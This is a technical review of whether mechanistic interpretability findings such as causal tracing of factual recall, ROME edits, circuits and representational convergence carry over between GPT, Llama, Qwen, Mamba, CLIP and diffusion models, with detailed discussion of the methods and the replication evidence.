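# Do Mechanistic Interpretability Findings Transfer Across Architectures and Modalities?

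## What an interpretability finding is and what it means for one to transfer

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes this from behavioural testing, which looks only at which outputs follow which inputs. A typical finding identifies what one part of a network does, for example that a group of layers retrieves facts about people and places, or that a direction in the internal states governs whether a chatbot refuses a request.

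Much of the early interpretability work studied image classifiers. In the 2010s, researchers found that the first layers of these networks respond to edges and the deeper ones to more complex patterns, and the same style of analysis was later applied to language models. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the vast majority of the research covers only three families of models: convolutional image models, text models built on BERT (a Google model from 2018 that fills in missing words) and text models of the GPT type. Future systems may have other architectures, and most will probably handle images as well as text, so whether a finding holds outside the model that produced it is a practical question. Answering it takes some knowledge of how the models differ.

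### The decoder-only transformer

GPT, Llama and Qwen are decoder-only language models. Given some text, they output a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). All three use the transformer architecture, which turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers called an embedding) and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers.

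A layer does not replace the vectors it receives. It adds to them, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. For token *i* and layer *l*:

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here h is the hidden state, the vector for that token at that depth, and a and m are the contributions of the layer's two components, attention and the MLP. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token into next-token probabilities.

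Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads in parallel, and each head computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. The head compares one token's query with the tokens' keys, turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the residual stream. In a decoder-only model, a causal mask limits each token to itself and the tokens before it, so the state at the end of "The Space Needle" cannot contain anything about the words that follow.

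The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. Its first matrix expands the vector to a larger width, a nonlinear function suppresses some entries, and its second matrix projects the result back to the original size. As Barez and colleagues summarize, attention heads usually route and combine information across tokens, while MLPs transform it and often retrieve factual knowledge. Because the contributions are summed, a researcher can remove or replace one and see how the output changes.

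### How the other architectures differ

A state-space model also predicts the next token, but without attention. It reads tokens in order and keeps a state *s* of fixed size. Each token *x* updates the state, and the model then computes an output *y* from it: sₜ = A·sₜ₋₁ + B·xₜ and yₜ = C·sₜ. In Mamba (Gu and Dao, 2023), the best-known example, these update rules vary with the current token, so the network can retain some inputs and let others fade. The state still has to compress the context, which attention keeps available in full. Mamba also has no separate MLP. It stacks copies of a single block, which multiplies the outputs of a recurrent path and a gating path and adds the result to a residual stream.

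A contrastive text encoder such as CLIP's is trained to match captions with images rather than to predict words. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, trains a text network and an image network together to pick out the true pairs among the N × N possible pairings of N images and N captions. Its training set contained 400 million pairs (*Machine Learning for Brain Disorders*, 2023). The base text network in the original CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), is a transformer with 12 layers and 63 million parameters. Like GPT, it has a causal mask. It does not mask the padding after a short caption, so the padding positions also pick up information about the text (*Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, 2024).

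Vision encoders turn an image into vectors. Convolutional encoders slide small filters across the image, while a vision transformer cuts it into patches and treats each patch as a token. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that this design can work without convolutions. Vision transformers normally have no causal mask, since an image has no reading order, so every patch can attend to every other. The version in CLIP also has one extra token for information about the whole image (*Pay Attention to Your Neighbours*, 2024).

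Text-to-image diffusion models start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of many steps until a picture remains. In Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, a CLIP text encoder processes the prompt and a UNet, a network of convolutions and attention, removes the noise. The UNet receives the text through cross-attention layers, where the image features supply the queries and the text supplies the keys and values, as *MRI Image Generation Based on Text Prompts* (2025) explains. Newer systems replace the UNet with a diffusion transformer. A location in a diffusion model includes the denoising step as well as the layer, because the same layer runs at every step and may matter early but not late.

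A multimodal language model is usually a decoder-only model with a vision encoder attached. A projection layer converts the encoder's output into vectors of the same size as word embeddings, and the language model receives these as additional tokens before or among the words. Most of the network may therefore be an ordinary language model, but it now receives inputs unlike those it was originally trained on.

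### Causal tracing, step by step

Many of the disputes about transfer go back to one experiment in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). The experiment uses causal tracing, a form of activation patching, which means copying an internal state from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. One of the prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". The procedure needs three runs.

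1. In the clean run, the researcher feeds in the prompt and records every hidden state, along with the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The rest of the prompt stays as it was. The probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, the noise remains, but at one chosen token and one chosen layer the researcher puts back the state from the clean run. Everything downstream then runs as usual. If "Seattle" recovers, that one state carried information on which the answer depends.

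Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map of the network. The number at each point of the map is the indirect effect:

IE = P(answer, corrupted run with one state restored) − P(answer, corrupted run)

The total effect, P(answer, clean run) − P(answer, corrupted run), measures how much the corruption lowered the answer's probability. In an invented example, "Seattle" has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run and 0.10 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 0.50. Restoring the state at the last token of "Needle" in a middle layer raises the probability to 0.35, so the indirect effect there is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25. Restoring the state at "in" in the same layer raises it only to 0.11, an indirect effect of 0.01. If restoring the middle-layer state at the subject's last token has an indirect effect of 0.05 for a second fact, the average indirect effect over the two facts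 is 0.15.

Papers scale this quantity differently. Meng and colleagues report the plain difference in probability. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, divide it by the total effect, so the 0.25 in the invented example would become 0.5. Readers have to convert the figures before comparing the two papers.

The choice of corruption matters too. Meng and colleagues used noise with three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings and sampled it ten times for each prompt. With much weaker noise, the gap between the clean and corrupted runs became too small for them to distinguish the effects of different states.

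### The reference case: factual recall in GPT models

The main experiment used GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and 1,000 factual statements that the model completes correctly. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.47% in the corrupted ones, and the reported average total effect was 18.6 percentage points.

Two places on the map stood out. The late site lies in the last layers at the last token of the prompt. Nobody should be surprised by it, since the model reads its prediction from exactly there. The early site was the discovery: it lies in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, several words before the model has to produce an answer. Restoring a single hidden state there, at layer 15, raised the probability of the right answer by 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the total effect. (The paper's appendix has the probability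 rising from 8.47% to 15.0% for what appears to be the same measurement, which would make it about 6.5 points. The early site is prominent on either figure.)

Meng and colleagues then tested which component was responsible. Restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token had an average effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. They restored ten neighbouring layers at once to get these figures, because restoring the output of a single MLP or attention module generally had a negligible effect. The effect was therefore "located" only to within ten layers, which is about a fifth of GPT-2 XL and would be more than a third of a 28-layer model.

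A further test restored a hidden state at the subject as before, but froze the later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention outputs in the same way produced no such pattern. The lower states therefore seem to have their effect through the MLPs between them and the higher states.

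From this, the paper proposed a mechanism in which the middle-layer MLPs take in a representation of the subject and output memorized properties of it. These properties would then accumulate in the residual stream at the subject's last token, and attention in the higher layers would copy them to the end of the prompt. This is a fairly specific localization claim, since it names a component, a range of layers and a token position.

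The claim describes an average, and some individual facts don't fit it. For a prompt about the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the last word of the name. The average pattern recurred in GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), although the layers where the effects peaked varied by model. Attention in the first few layers at the subject's last token also had a more visible role in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2.

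Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, tests the mechanism by trying to rewrite facts where the model is thought to store them. It treats the second matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is the MLP's internal activation at the last token of the subject, averaged over several short texts that end in the subject's name. ROME optimizes a value v so that, when the MLP outputs v at that token, the model gives the new answer ("Paris" for the Space Needle) and what it says about the subject otherwise changes little. It then adds a rank-one matrix to W: W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. C summarizes the keys that ordinary text produces, which keeps interference with other memories low, and Λ is chosen so that W′k equals v.

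When 7,500 false statements were inserted one at a time into GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one in 100% of cases, after rounding, and for 96.4% of paraphrases. On questions about similar subjects, the true answer remained more probable than the inserted one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits generalized best in the middle layers at the last subject token. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* took this as confirmation of its tracing results, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites later work that found flaws in the technique.

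### Features, circuits, probes and steering vectors

Another kind of finding is a feature, a direction or unit in a network's activations that stands for a recognizable property of the input, such as the colour blue. Researchers mostly look for directions, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Barez and colleagues add the demanding requirement that strengthening or suppressing a feature should also change the behaviour that goes with it.

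A circuit is a subset of a model's components that together carry out a task. A standard example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. One attention head records, at each position, which token came before. A second head uses these records to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it. Researchers usually evaluate a proposed circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance on the task that remains when they disable every other component.

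A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as whether a sentence is true, from a model's activations. High accuracy means that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. Barez and colleagues recommend following a probe with an intervention before drawing any causal conclusion.

A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A popular way to compute one for refusal is to take the average activations over prompts that the model refuses and subtract the average over prompts that it answers. Adding a multiple of this difference makes refusal more likely, and subtracting it makes refusal less likely.

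*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" can stand for different quantities in different papers, so two groups may report the same circuit after measuring different things.

### Three meanings of transfer

"Transfer" is just as ambiguous. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* treats the transfer of methods and the transfer of conclusions as separate questions. In safety work, the word also commonly refers to the transfer of a particular vector or classifier. The reference case can illustrate all three senses.

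**The method transfers** if it gives informative results on a new model. Causal tracing did so within the GPT family, once the noise was rescaled to suit the embeddings of GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. It also worked in Mamba after Sharma and colleagues adapted it. They replaced the subject with a different one (Pelé for Michael Jordan) instead of adding noise, and traced the internal states of Mamba's blocks in place of a transformer's attention and MLP outputs. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, applied another form of activation patching to twelve language models, including hybrids that combine attention with recurrent layers. Outside language models, a more basic obstacle is that the indirect effect is calculated from the probability of an answer, which neither CLIP's text encoder nor an image generator outputs. Researchers therefore have to choose another measure of recovery,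 and their results will depend partly on that choice.

**The claim transfers** if the same statement is true of the new model. This depends heavily on how much the statement includes. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five respects in which components of two models might correspond:

- function, or what the component does
- position, either absolute (layer 15) or relative (a third of the way up)
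- development, or when in training it appears
- relation, or how it interacts with other components
- configuration, or the region it occupies in the space of weights or activations

"Layer 15 matters most" is a claim about absolute position, and it already fails to carry over to other GPT models. The claim that MLPs at the last subject token retrieve the fact does hold in those models, because it is mainly about function. In Mamba, Sharma and colleagues again found an early and a late site, but no component that specialized in the early site as MLPs do in GPT. Mamba has no MLPs, so the claim as worded could not be true of it. Claims can also fail to transfer between models that share an architecture. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports the GPT pattern in Llama but a larger role for early attention layers in Qwen. Here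 the method seems to transfer although the claim does not, and finding that difference required a working method.

**The object transfers** if the vector, probe or circuit that researchers extracted from one model works in another. In the reference case, the object is the rank-one matrix that makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris. GPT-2 XL's matrix can't be added to GPT-J, because GPT-2 XL's hidden states have 1,600 entries and GPT-J's have 4,096. Equal sizes would not be enough either. Nothing makes two training runs that start from different random numbers assign the same meaning to the same coordinates, just as, in Trott's example, the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. ROME worked about as well on GPT-J as on GPT-2 XL, but only because Meng and colleagues computed new keys and values inside GPT-J for each edit. The method transferred, and so did much of the claim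 behind it.

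## Three views on how far findings transfer

Interpretability researchers disagree about how far a result from GPT-2 XL applies to a model nobody has examined yet. Some expect most results to carry over, because networks trained on similar problems develop similar internals. Others treat a result as a fact about one network until somebody repeats it in another. A third group thinks whether a result transfers depends on how abstractly it is worded.

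### The case for convergence

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) contains the best-known statement of the optimistic view, which it calls universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Its main example is the curve detector, a unit in an image classifier that responds to curved edges in one orientation. An early layer of InceptionV1, a convolutional network, has a family of these detectors that together cover every orientation and respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each detector receives positive weights from simpler curve and line detectors arranged along the curve it responds to. Olah and colleagues understood this arrangement well enough to set the weights by hand and get units that behaved much like the learned ones.

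They also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, along with units that respond to the border between finely and coarsely patterned areas. Some such low-level features formed even in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. Olah and colleagues still called their evidence "anecdotal". Two units can respond to many of the same pictures but do different jobs, as a fur detector and a dog-body detector would. A proper demonstration would require characterizing several features in several networks and showing that the same weights connect them, which they had not yet done. They suspected that universality is true, but left open whether low-level vision is typical.

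If universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and use it to look up the features of each new network. If it is mostly false, they would have to study a few important models and hope that those models stop changing every year. Olah and colleagues also allowed for intermediate cases, where some lessons carry over and researchers have to learn others from scratch.

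Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, made a broader claim. They hypothesized that networks with different objectives, data and modalities are converging on one shared statistical model of reality, which they likened to Plato's ideal world behind the shadows on the cave wall. Two networks number their coordinates differently, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network places close together. They gave both networks the same *n* items, listed each item's *k* nearest neighbours in each network, and counted the overlap:

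score = (neighbours that appear on both lists) / k, averaged over all items

The vision model receives pictures, and the language model receives their captions. A score of 1 means the two models have identical neighbour lists, and unrelated lists score about k/n.

Among 78 vision models with varied architectures and training, those that performed well on many visual tasks had more similar representations than the weak ones did. Better language models also had representations more like those of vision models, even when neither had been trained on the other's kind of data. Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for this. First, fewer representations are good for many tasks than for a few, so broad training narrows the range of options. Second, a larger network is more likely to come close to the best representation, if there is one. Third, deep networks tend towards simple solutions, which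 should keep large networks from each arriving at different, complicated ones.

They also derived convergence in an idealized world. It consists of discrete events, and each modality records every event without losing information. A contrastive learner has to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. At the optimum, the inner product of its vectors for observations *a* and *b* is

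⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ] + c

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance, and *c* is a constant. If two events each have a probability of 0.1 and occur together with probability 0.05, the ratio is 5 and the logarithm is about 1.6. These probabilities are the same whether the events are recorded as pictures or as sentences, so a learner trained on pictures and one trained on text arrive at the same inner products.

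Real pictures and sentences lose information. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which no photograph conveys, and accept that such gaps may limit the agreement between modalities. They also expect special-purpose systems to diverge, because their argument covers only models that have to do many things well.

Later papers prove convergence in other cases. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) proves exact convergence for deep linear networks, which are simplified networks without nonlinear functions. It also shows that most of the equally good solutions for these networks are not shared, so something in training must select the shared ones. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) studies models that learn by predicting the representation of one view of the world from another. It shows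 that if two modalities depict the same world and their training pairs link the same states of it, the learned representations are identical up to a rotation.

Someone who holds this view would expect a new, capable, broadly trained model to contain familiar features and circuits, and the remaining differences to shrink as models grow.

### What the similarity scores support

The highest agreement between vision and language models in the original study was about 0.16, meaning fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours matched. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 reflects strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment, and much of the later criticism addresses that question.

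*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger models can score higher on similarity measures for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Width can raise scores because centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure that compares the overall geometry of two representations, gives even unrelated data a positive score that grows with the length of the vectors relative to the number of test items. Depth can also raise scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. A 12-layer and a 24-layer model have 288 such pairs, and the highest of 288 chance scores will be well above a typical one.

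To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and recomputed the best match many times. The score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed, τ, becomes the new zero:

corrected score = max(0, (score − τ) / (1 − τ))

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and presented this as a refinement of the hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) similarly distinguishes shared relations from shared distances. The distinction matters because the idealized derivation implies equal distances across networks, as *From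 Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out, while the nearest-neighbour score does not compare them.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. In a set of 1,024 pictures, two models may pick the same neighbour for a car only because the set contains nothing closer. With millions of pictures, the vision model may pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged sets, so the measure still worked. Agreement between vision and language remained steady only when Koepke and colleagues raised the number of neighbours to 1% of the enlarged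 set. Ten out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so they interpret the surviving "local" agreement of Gröger and colleagues as agreement on broad categories.

Koepke and colleagues also tested whether stronger language models still align better with vision models. For recent models, the trend partly continued on benchmarks of text prediction and common sense but levelled off on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge.

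Some critics accept the measurements but reject the Platonic interpretation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations cannot settle what an internal state represents. A state that activates for horses, and for cows on a dark night, might represent horses or the whole mixed class. Interpretability researchers face the same problem when they give features in two models the same name.

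This evidence has two limits as a guide to whether mechanistic findings transfer, and the dispute over the Platonic representation hypothesis tends to obscure them. Taking the best match over all pairs of layers discards information about depth, so even a high score can't show that two models do the same thing at the same depth. Two networks could also arrange their inputs identically but compute that arrangement through different components. The scores do suggest that findings will transfer more easily between two language models, or between two vision models, than between a language model and a vision model.

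### One model at a time

Similarity between models may also come from their architecture rather than from a shared reality. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which covers language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, reports a CKA similarity score of 0.864 between randomly initialized models and only 0.612 between trained ones. A good part of the similarity therefore seems to come from the transformer design. If so, it gives little reason to expect the same similarity in Mamba or a diffusion UNet.

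Some researchers want every finding repeated because a trained network is the product of its architecture, objective, dataset and random starting weights, and changing any of these may change where a computation takes place. For example, a text encoder trained only to match captions with pictures never has to complete a sentence, so its training does not directly favor a mechanism for completing facts. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) notes that researchers who identify a circuit in GPT-2 Small typically do not know whether it exists in GPT-2 Medium, or in a copy of GPT-2 Small trained from another random seed (the number that determines the starting weights).

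Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, tested the role of chance by training GPT-like models repeatedly, changing only the random seed between runs of the same configuration. They used 26 configurations, with 50 runs for each of the smaller ones (2, 4 or 8 layers) and five for each 12-layer one. For each attention head, they recorded the attention weights on a set of prompts and found the head with the most similar attention weights in the same layer of each retrained copy. They then averaged the similarity of these best matches over all copies.

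In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. The least stable layer in the 8- and 12-layer models was generally near the middle, and heads matched less well on longer prompts. When Bali and colleagues switched the optimizer from Adam to AdamW, which limits weight growth differently, the heads of the deeper models became much more stable, while predictive performance hardly changed. Two laboratories could therefore train about equally good models whose heads differ in reproducibility because of one routine setting. Bali and colleagues warn that circuits identified in a single model may be "stochastic artifacts".

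The largest models in these experiments had 124 million parameters, and the experiments compared attention heads, whereas the GPT result on factual recall is mainly about MLPs. The residual stream varied less across seeds than the heads that write to it, so findings about what the stream contains may be more reliable than findings about which head put it there. But many claims in the localization literature are about the middle layers, which were the hardest to reproduce here even with the same architecture, data and objective.

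On this view, researchers can use an earlier finding to decide where to look first in a new model, but they can't conclude anything about that model until they have checked. Some think this limit matters little. Trott discusses the objection that automated tools will soon find the circuits of each new model, so nobody will need to predict them, and answers that researchers would still need a theory to describe how those circuits resemble each other and differ.

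### Trott's levels of description

The view that transfer depends on the level of description starts from a question about meaning: what would it take for two models to have "the same" circuit? Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, an essay that restates the argument of the 2025 paper for a wider audience, imagines a researcher who discovers two "noun phrase heads" in layer 4 of Pythia-14M. This small language model has six layers with four heads each. The two heads connect adjectives with their nouns, such as "quick" and "brown" with "fox". The head numbers will not carry over to another model, but Trott's five axes of correspondence yield five claims that might:

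- Function: in each model there are heads whose removal disrupts the handling of noun phrases in a similar way.
- Position: these heads lie about two thirds of the way up.
- Development: they form after the model has read about 2 billion tokens.
- Relation: they take their input from simpler heads that attend to the previous word.
- Configuration: their weights occupy a similar region of weight space.

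Neuroscientists similarly classify cells by gene expression, connections, firing patterns and development, because no two brains are alike. Trott treats shared function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and says each further correspondence strengthens the case. Induction heads do well by this standard because they recur in models of various sizes with the same function and the same partner heads, at similar relative depths and points in training. As far as Trott knew, only the configurational axis remained untested.

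Trott's own experiment used an even simpler component, the 1-back head, which attends to the token just before the current one. The Pythia models suit such a study because their developers released nine random seeds for several sizes, with checkpoints from throughout training. Trott took four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, fed sentences from ten English stories to each seed at 16 checkpoints, and scored every head as follows:

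R = average of A(i, i−1) over all tokens from the second onwards

A(i, i−1) is the share of attention the head gives to the previous token when processing token *i*. A head that always attends only to the previous token scores 1.

Strong 1-back heads appeared at about the same time in every model, after roughly 1,000 training steps (2 billion tokens). A single curve fitted to all seeds and sizes accounted for 95% of the variation in the score of each model's best head. Larger models developed such heads slightly earlier and faster, and reached higher scores. Trott describes the timing of these heads as systematic, but not their position. In Pythia-14M they formed in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others, and across sizes they tended only weakly towards the middle layers.

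The regularity in timing is a little less impressive than it looks. Trott reports average correlations of 0.99 between training curves from models of the same size and 0.95 between those from different sizes, but any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly. All the models also share one design and one dataset. The experiment recorded where heads attend but did not remove any of them, so it does not show that heads have the same function by the test Trott's essay proposes. Trott acknowledges the last two limits and regards the study as an easy case that ought to work if generalization is possible at all.

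*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined heads that help identify the intended sense of an ambiguous word, again in nine seeds of Pythia-14M. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* reports that the layer of the most important heads also varied from seed to seed in that study.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) gives a more exact version of the configurational axis. In small transformers trained from different seeds, rotating one model's activation space onto the other's made features that had looked different match. If that holds generally, a probe or steering vector could transfer between such models after the right rotation, but results tied to individual weights would transfer less well.

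On this view, claims about function should hold most often in a new model, claims about relative depth and timing less often, and claims about exact position least often.

### Should methods be independent of architecture?

Some researchers apply the same reasoning to methods. If different architectures trained on the same data learn similar algorithms, interpretability should recover the algorithm and treat the details of attention or recurrence as its implementation. A method that can be stated without mentioning any architecture is then more likely to capture the algorithm than a quirk of one design. These researchers present such generality as only a weak sign that a method is good.

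Some object that generality is the wrong goal for now. Nobody can yet explain how even GPT-2 produces fluent English. Explaining one model, with whatever tools fit it, would be the hard part, and a second architecture should be easier. Safety might not even require a second one if developers could make the case for deploying the model they understand. The usual reply is that the most capable systems may not come from the current type of language model, in which case methods built closely around that type would only explain systems weaker than the ones that matter.

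The similarity scores are another reason for caution. CKA works on any network because it needs only activations, but network width distorted its results. A method that can be applied to any architecture can therefore still give results that depend on the architecture.

### Where the views part

The easiest way to test the disagreement is to compare where different models carry out the same task. Suppose one capable language model recalls facts through its middle MLPs and another mainly through early attention layers. This should surprise anyone who expects convergence, but not a researcher who treats each model as a separate case. Trott's approach allows for the difference as long as both models retrieve the fact, and the next question is whether they at least do so at the same relative depth.

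When a replication fails, the models may differ, or the two studies may have measured different things. Researchers who believe that models converge will tend to suspect the measurement. But results vary between training seeds, so a real difference is plausible even between near-identical models. Counting failed replications can't settle the disagreement, because any of them could have either cause.

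Whether the same features and circuits recur across models depends partly on what counts as the same. Two models might both contain an induction circuit but in differently numbered heads, and their matching features might line up only after a rotation. A theorist could then consider the features and circuits universal, even though an engineer could not take a probe built for one model and use it unchanged on the other.

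Editing and steering raise the more practical question of whether an intervention site that worked in one model will work in the next. If models converge, the published site would be a good default. Under the other two views, researchers should search again in each new model. Under any of the three, the place where a model holds information may not be the best place to change it.

The views also imply different amounts of safety work. If models converge, a laboratory could study a mechanism such as refusal in a small open model and rely on the result in a larger one. If every finding holds only for the model studied, each new release needs its own validation, and perhaps each retraining does too. If transfer depends on the level of description, the laboratory might keep the general claim that a direction in the activations controls refusal, but would have to recompute and test that direction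 in the model it intends to deploy.

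## Is factual recall found in the same place in other language models?

Factual recall is a good case for comparing the three views because researchers have repeated versions of the GPT experiment on newer transformers, on Mamba and on language models that do not generate text from left to right. If networks converge, all of these models should have the same early site as GPT, in the middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject.

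### Other decoder-only transformers

Choe and colleagues tested 17 decoder-only models: five GPT models, three Llama models, five Qwen2.5 models and four models with "DeepSeek-R1-Distill" in their names. DeepSeek made the last four by further training three Qwen models and one Llama model on the outputs of its larger R1 model, so despite their names they are not a fourth independent family.

The models correctly completed 100 test facts from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built for their editing experiments. Three experiments followed, all at the last token of the subject.

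The first was ordinary causal tracing of attention and MLP outputs. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, the early MLPs had large effects, as expected. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek distillation of the same size, the early attention layers stood out instead. Choe and colleagues measured how unevenly the effects were spread over the layers with the Gini coefficient:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Eᵢ − Eⱼ| / (2L · Σᵢ Eᵢ)

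Eᵢ is the effect of layer *i* and L is the number of layers. G is 0 if every layer contributes equally and approaches 1 if a single layer contributes everything. The attention effects were concentrated in the fourth layer in both Qwen-based models and spread more evenly across layers in GPT-2 XL and Llama.

The second experiment was severing, the test in which Meng and colleagues froze a component's outputs at their corrupted values. For each model, Choe and colleagues severed the layers with the most concentrated effects and recorded how far the indirect effect fell:

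| Model | Fall after severing attention | Fall after severing MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

On this test, Qwen looks much like Llama. Choe and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the method, since information can bypass a blocked attention layer. They then turned to a third experiment.

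In this knockout experiment, researchers set the attention or MLP updates at the subject's last token to zero in five consecutive layers. They then counted how many of the model's 50 most probable tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Blocking early MLPs greatly reduced this count in GPT-2 XL and Llama. In the two Qwen-based models, blocking early attention also caused a large drop. The count includes any words associated with the subject, whether or not the right answer is among them, so a layer that only helps the model recognize the Space Needle could affect it as much as one that retrieves the Space Needle's location.

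None of these four models has more than about 1.5 billion parameters. The results for the other 13 models, in the paper's appendix, are less consistent. Across the Qwen family, early MLPs and early attention both contribute in causal tracing. GPT-2 Large also has a clear early-attention effect, although the GPT family is supposed to lack one. Llama-3.2-3B shows no such effect in causal tracing but performs worse when the knockout removes its early attention. Llama-3.1-8B follows the GPT pattern throughout, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen distillation gives inconsistent results.

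Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, independently traced the chat versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using the same type of noise but a different set of facts. The early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token were the main early site in both models, and early attention made a secondary contribution in Qwen. *Too Late to Recall* (2025), which uses attribution patching (a faster, gradient-based approximation of activation patching), reports early effects from both MLPs and attention in every language model it tested.

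Early attention thus seems to contribute more to factual recall in Qwen than in most GPT and Llama models. The evidence for the stronger claim, that Qwen recalls facts through attention *rather than* MLPs, comes mainly from the smallest models and from two of the three experiments.

### Mamba

Mamba is a harder test because it has neither attention nor MLPs. Sharma and colleagues compared Mamba-2.8b with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. Each layer of Mamba is a MambaBlock, which adds an output *o* to the residual stream:

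o = Wₒ (s ⊗ g)

The symbol ⊗ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of the two vectors. The recurrent path produces *s*. In this path, a matrix W_a transforms the hidden state, a short convolution mixes in the few preceding tokens, and the state-space update adds information retained from earlier text. The gating path produces *g* by applying a matrix W_g and a nonlinear function to the current token alone. The recurrent path therefore resembles attention, because it moves information between positions, and the gate somewhat resembles an MLP. If this similarity extends to their roles in factual recall, the gate should have the larger effect at the early site.

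Mamba has an early and a late site, as GPT does, but none of the signals tested in its blocks clearly matches the role of the MLP. Sharma and colleagues traced 400 facts of six kinds, such as the sport an athlete plays and the city where a company has its headquarters. Restoring whole hidden states had effects at both sites. They then restored three signals from each block separately, ten layers at a time. The recurrent output *s* had strong effects only at the late site, much like attention in GPT. The block's full output *o* had strong effects at both sites. The gate *g* had more effect at the early site than at the late one, but its effects were very weak. In Pythia, the MLP outputs mattered at the early site and not at the late one.

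The severing results were similarly mixed. At the subject's last token, up to about layer 27, blocking any one of *s*, *g* and *o* reduced the effect of a restored state. Blocking *o* reduced it the most, followed by *g* and then *s*. Since *o* is computed from *s* and *g*, this ranking mostly confirms that both contribute.

The division by depth was much clearer. Restoring the state at the subject's last token had a strong effect up to layer 46 of 64 and almost none in later layers, where restoring the state at the end of the prompt had a strong effect instead. This change was more abrupt than in Pythia.

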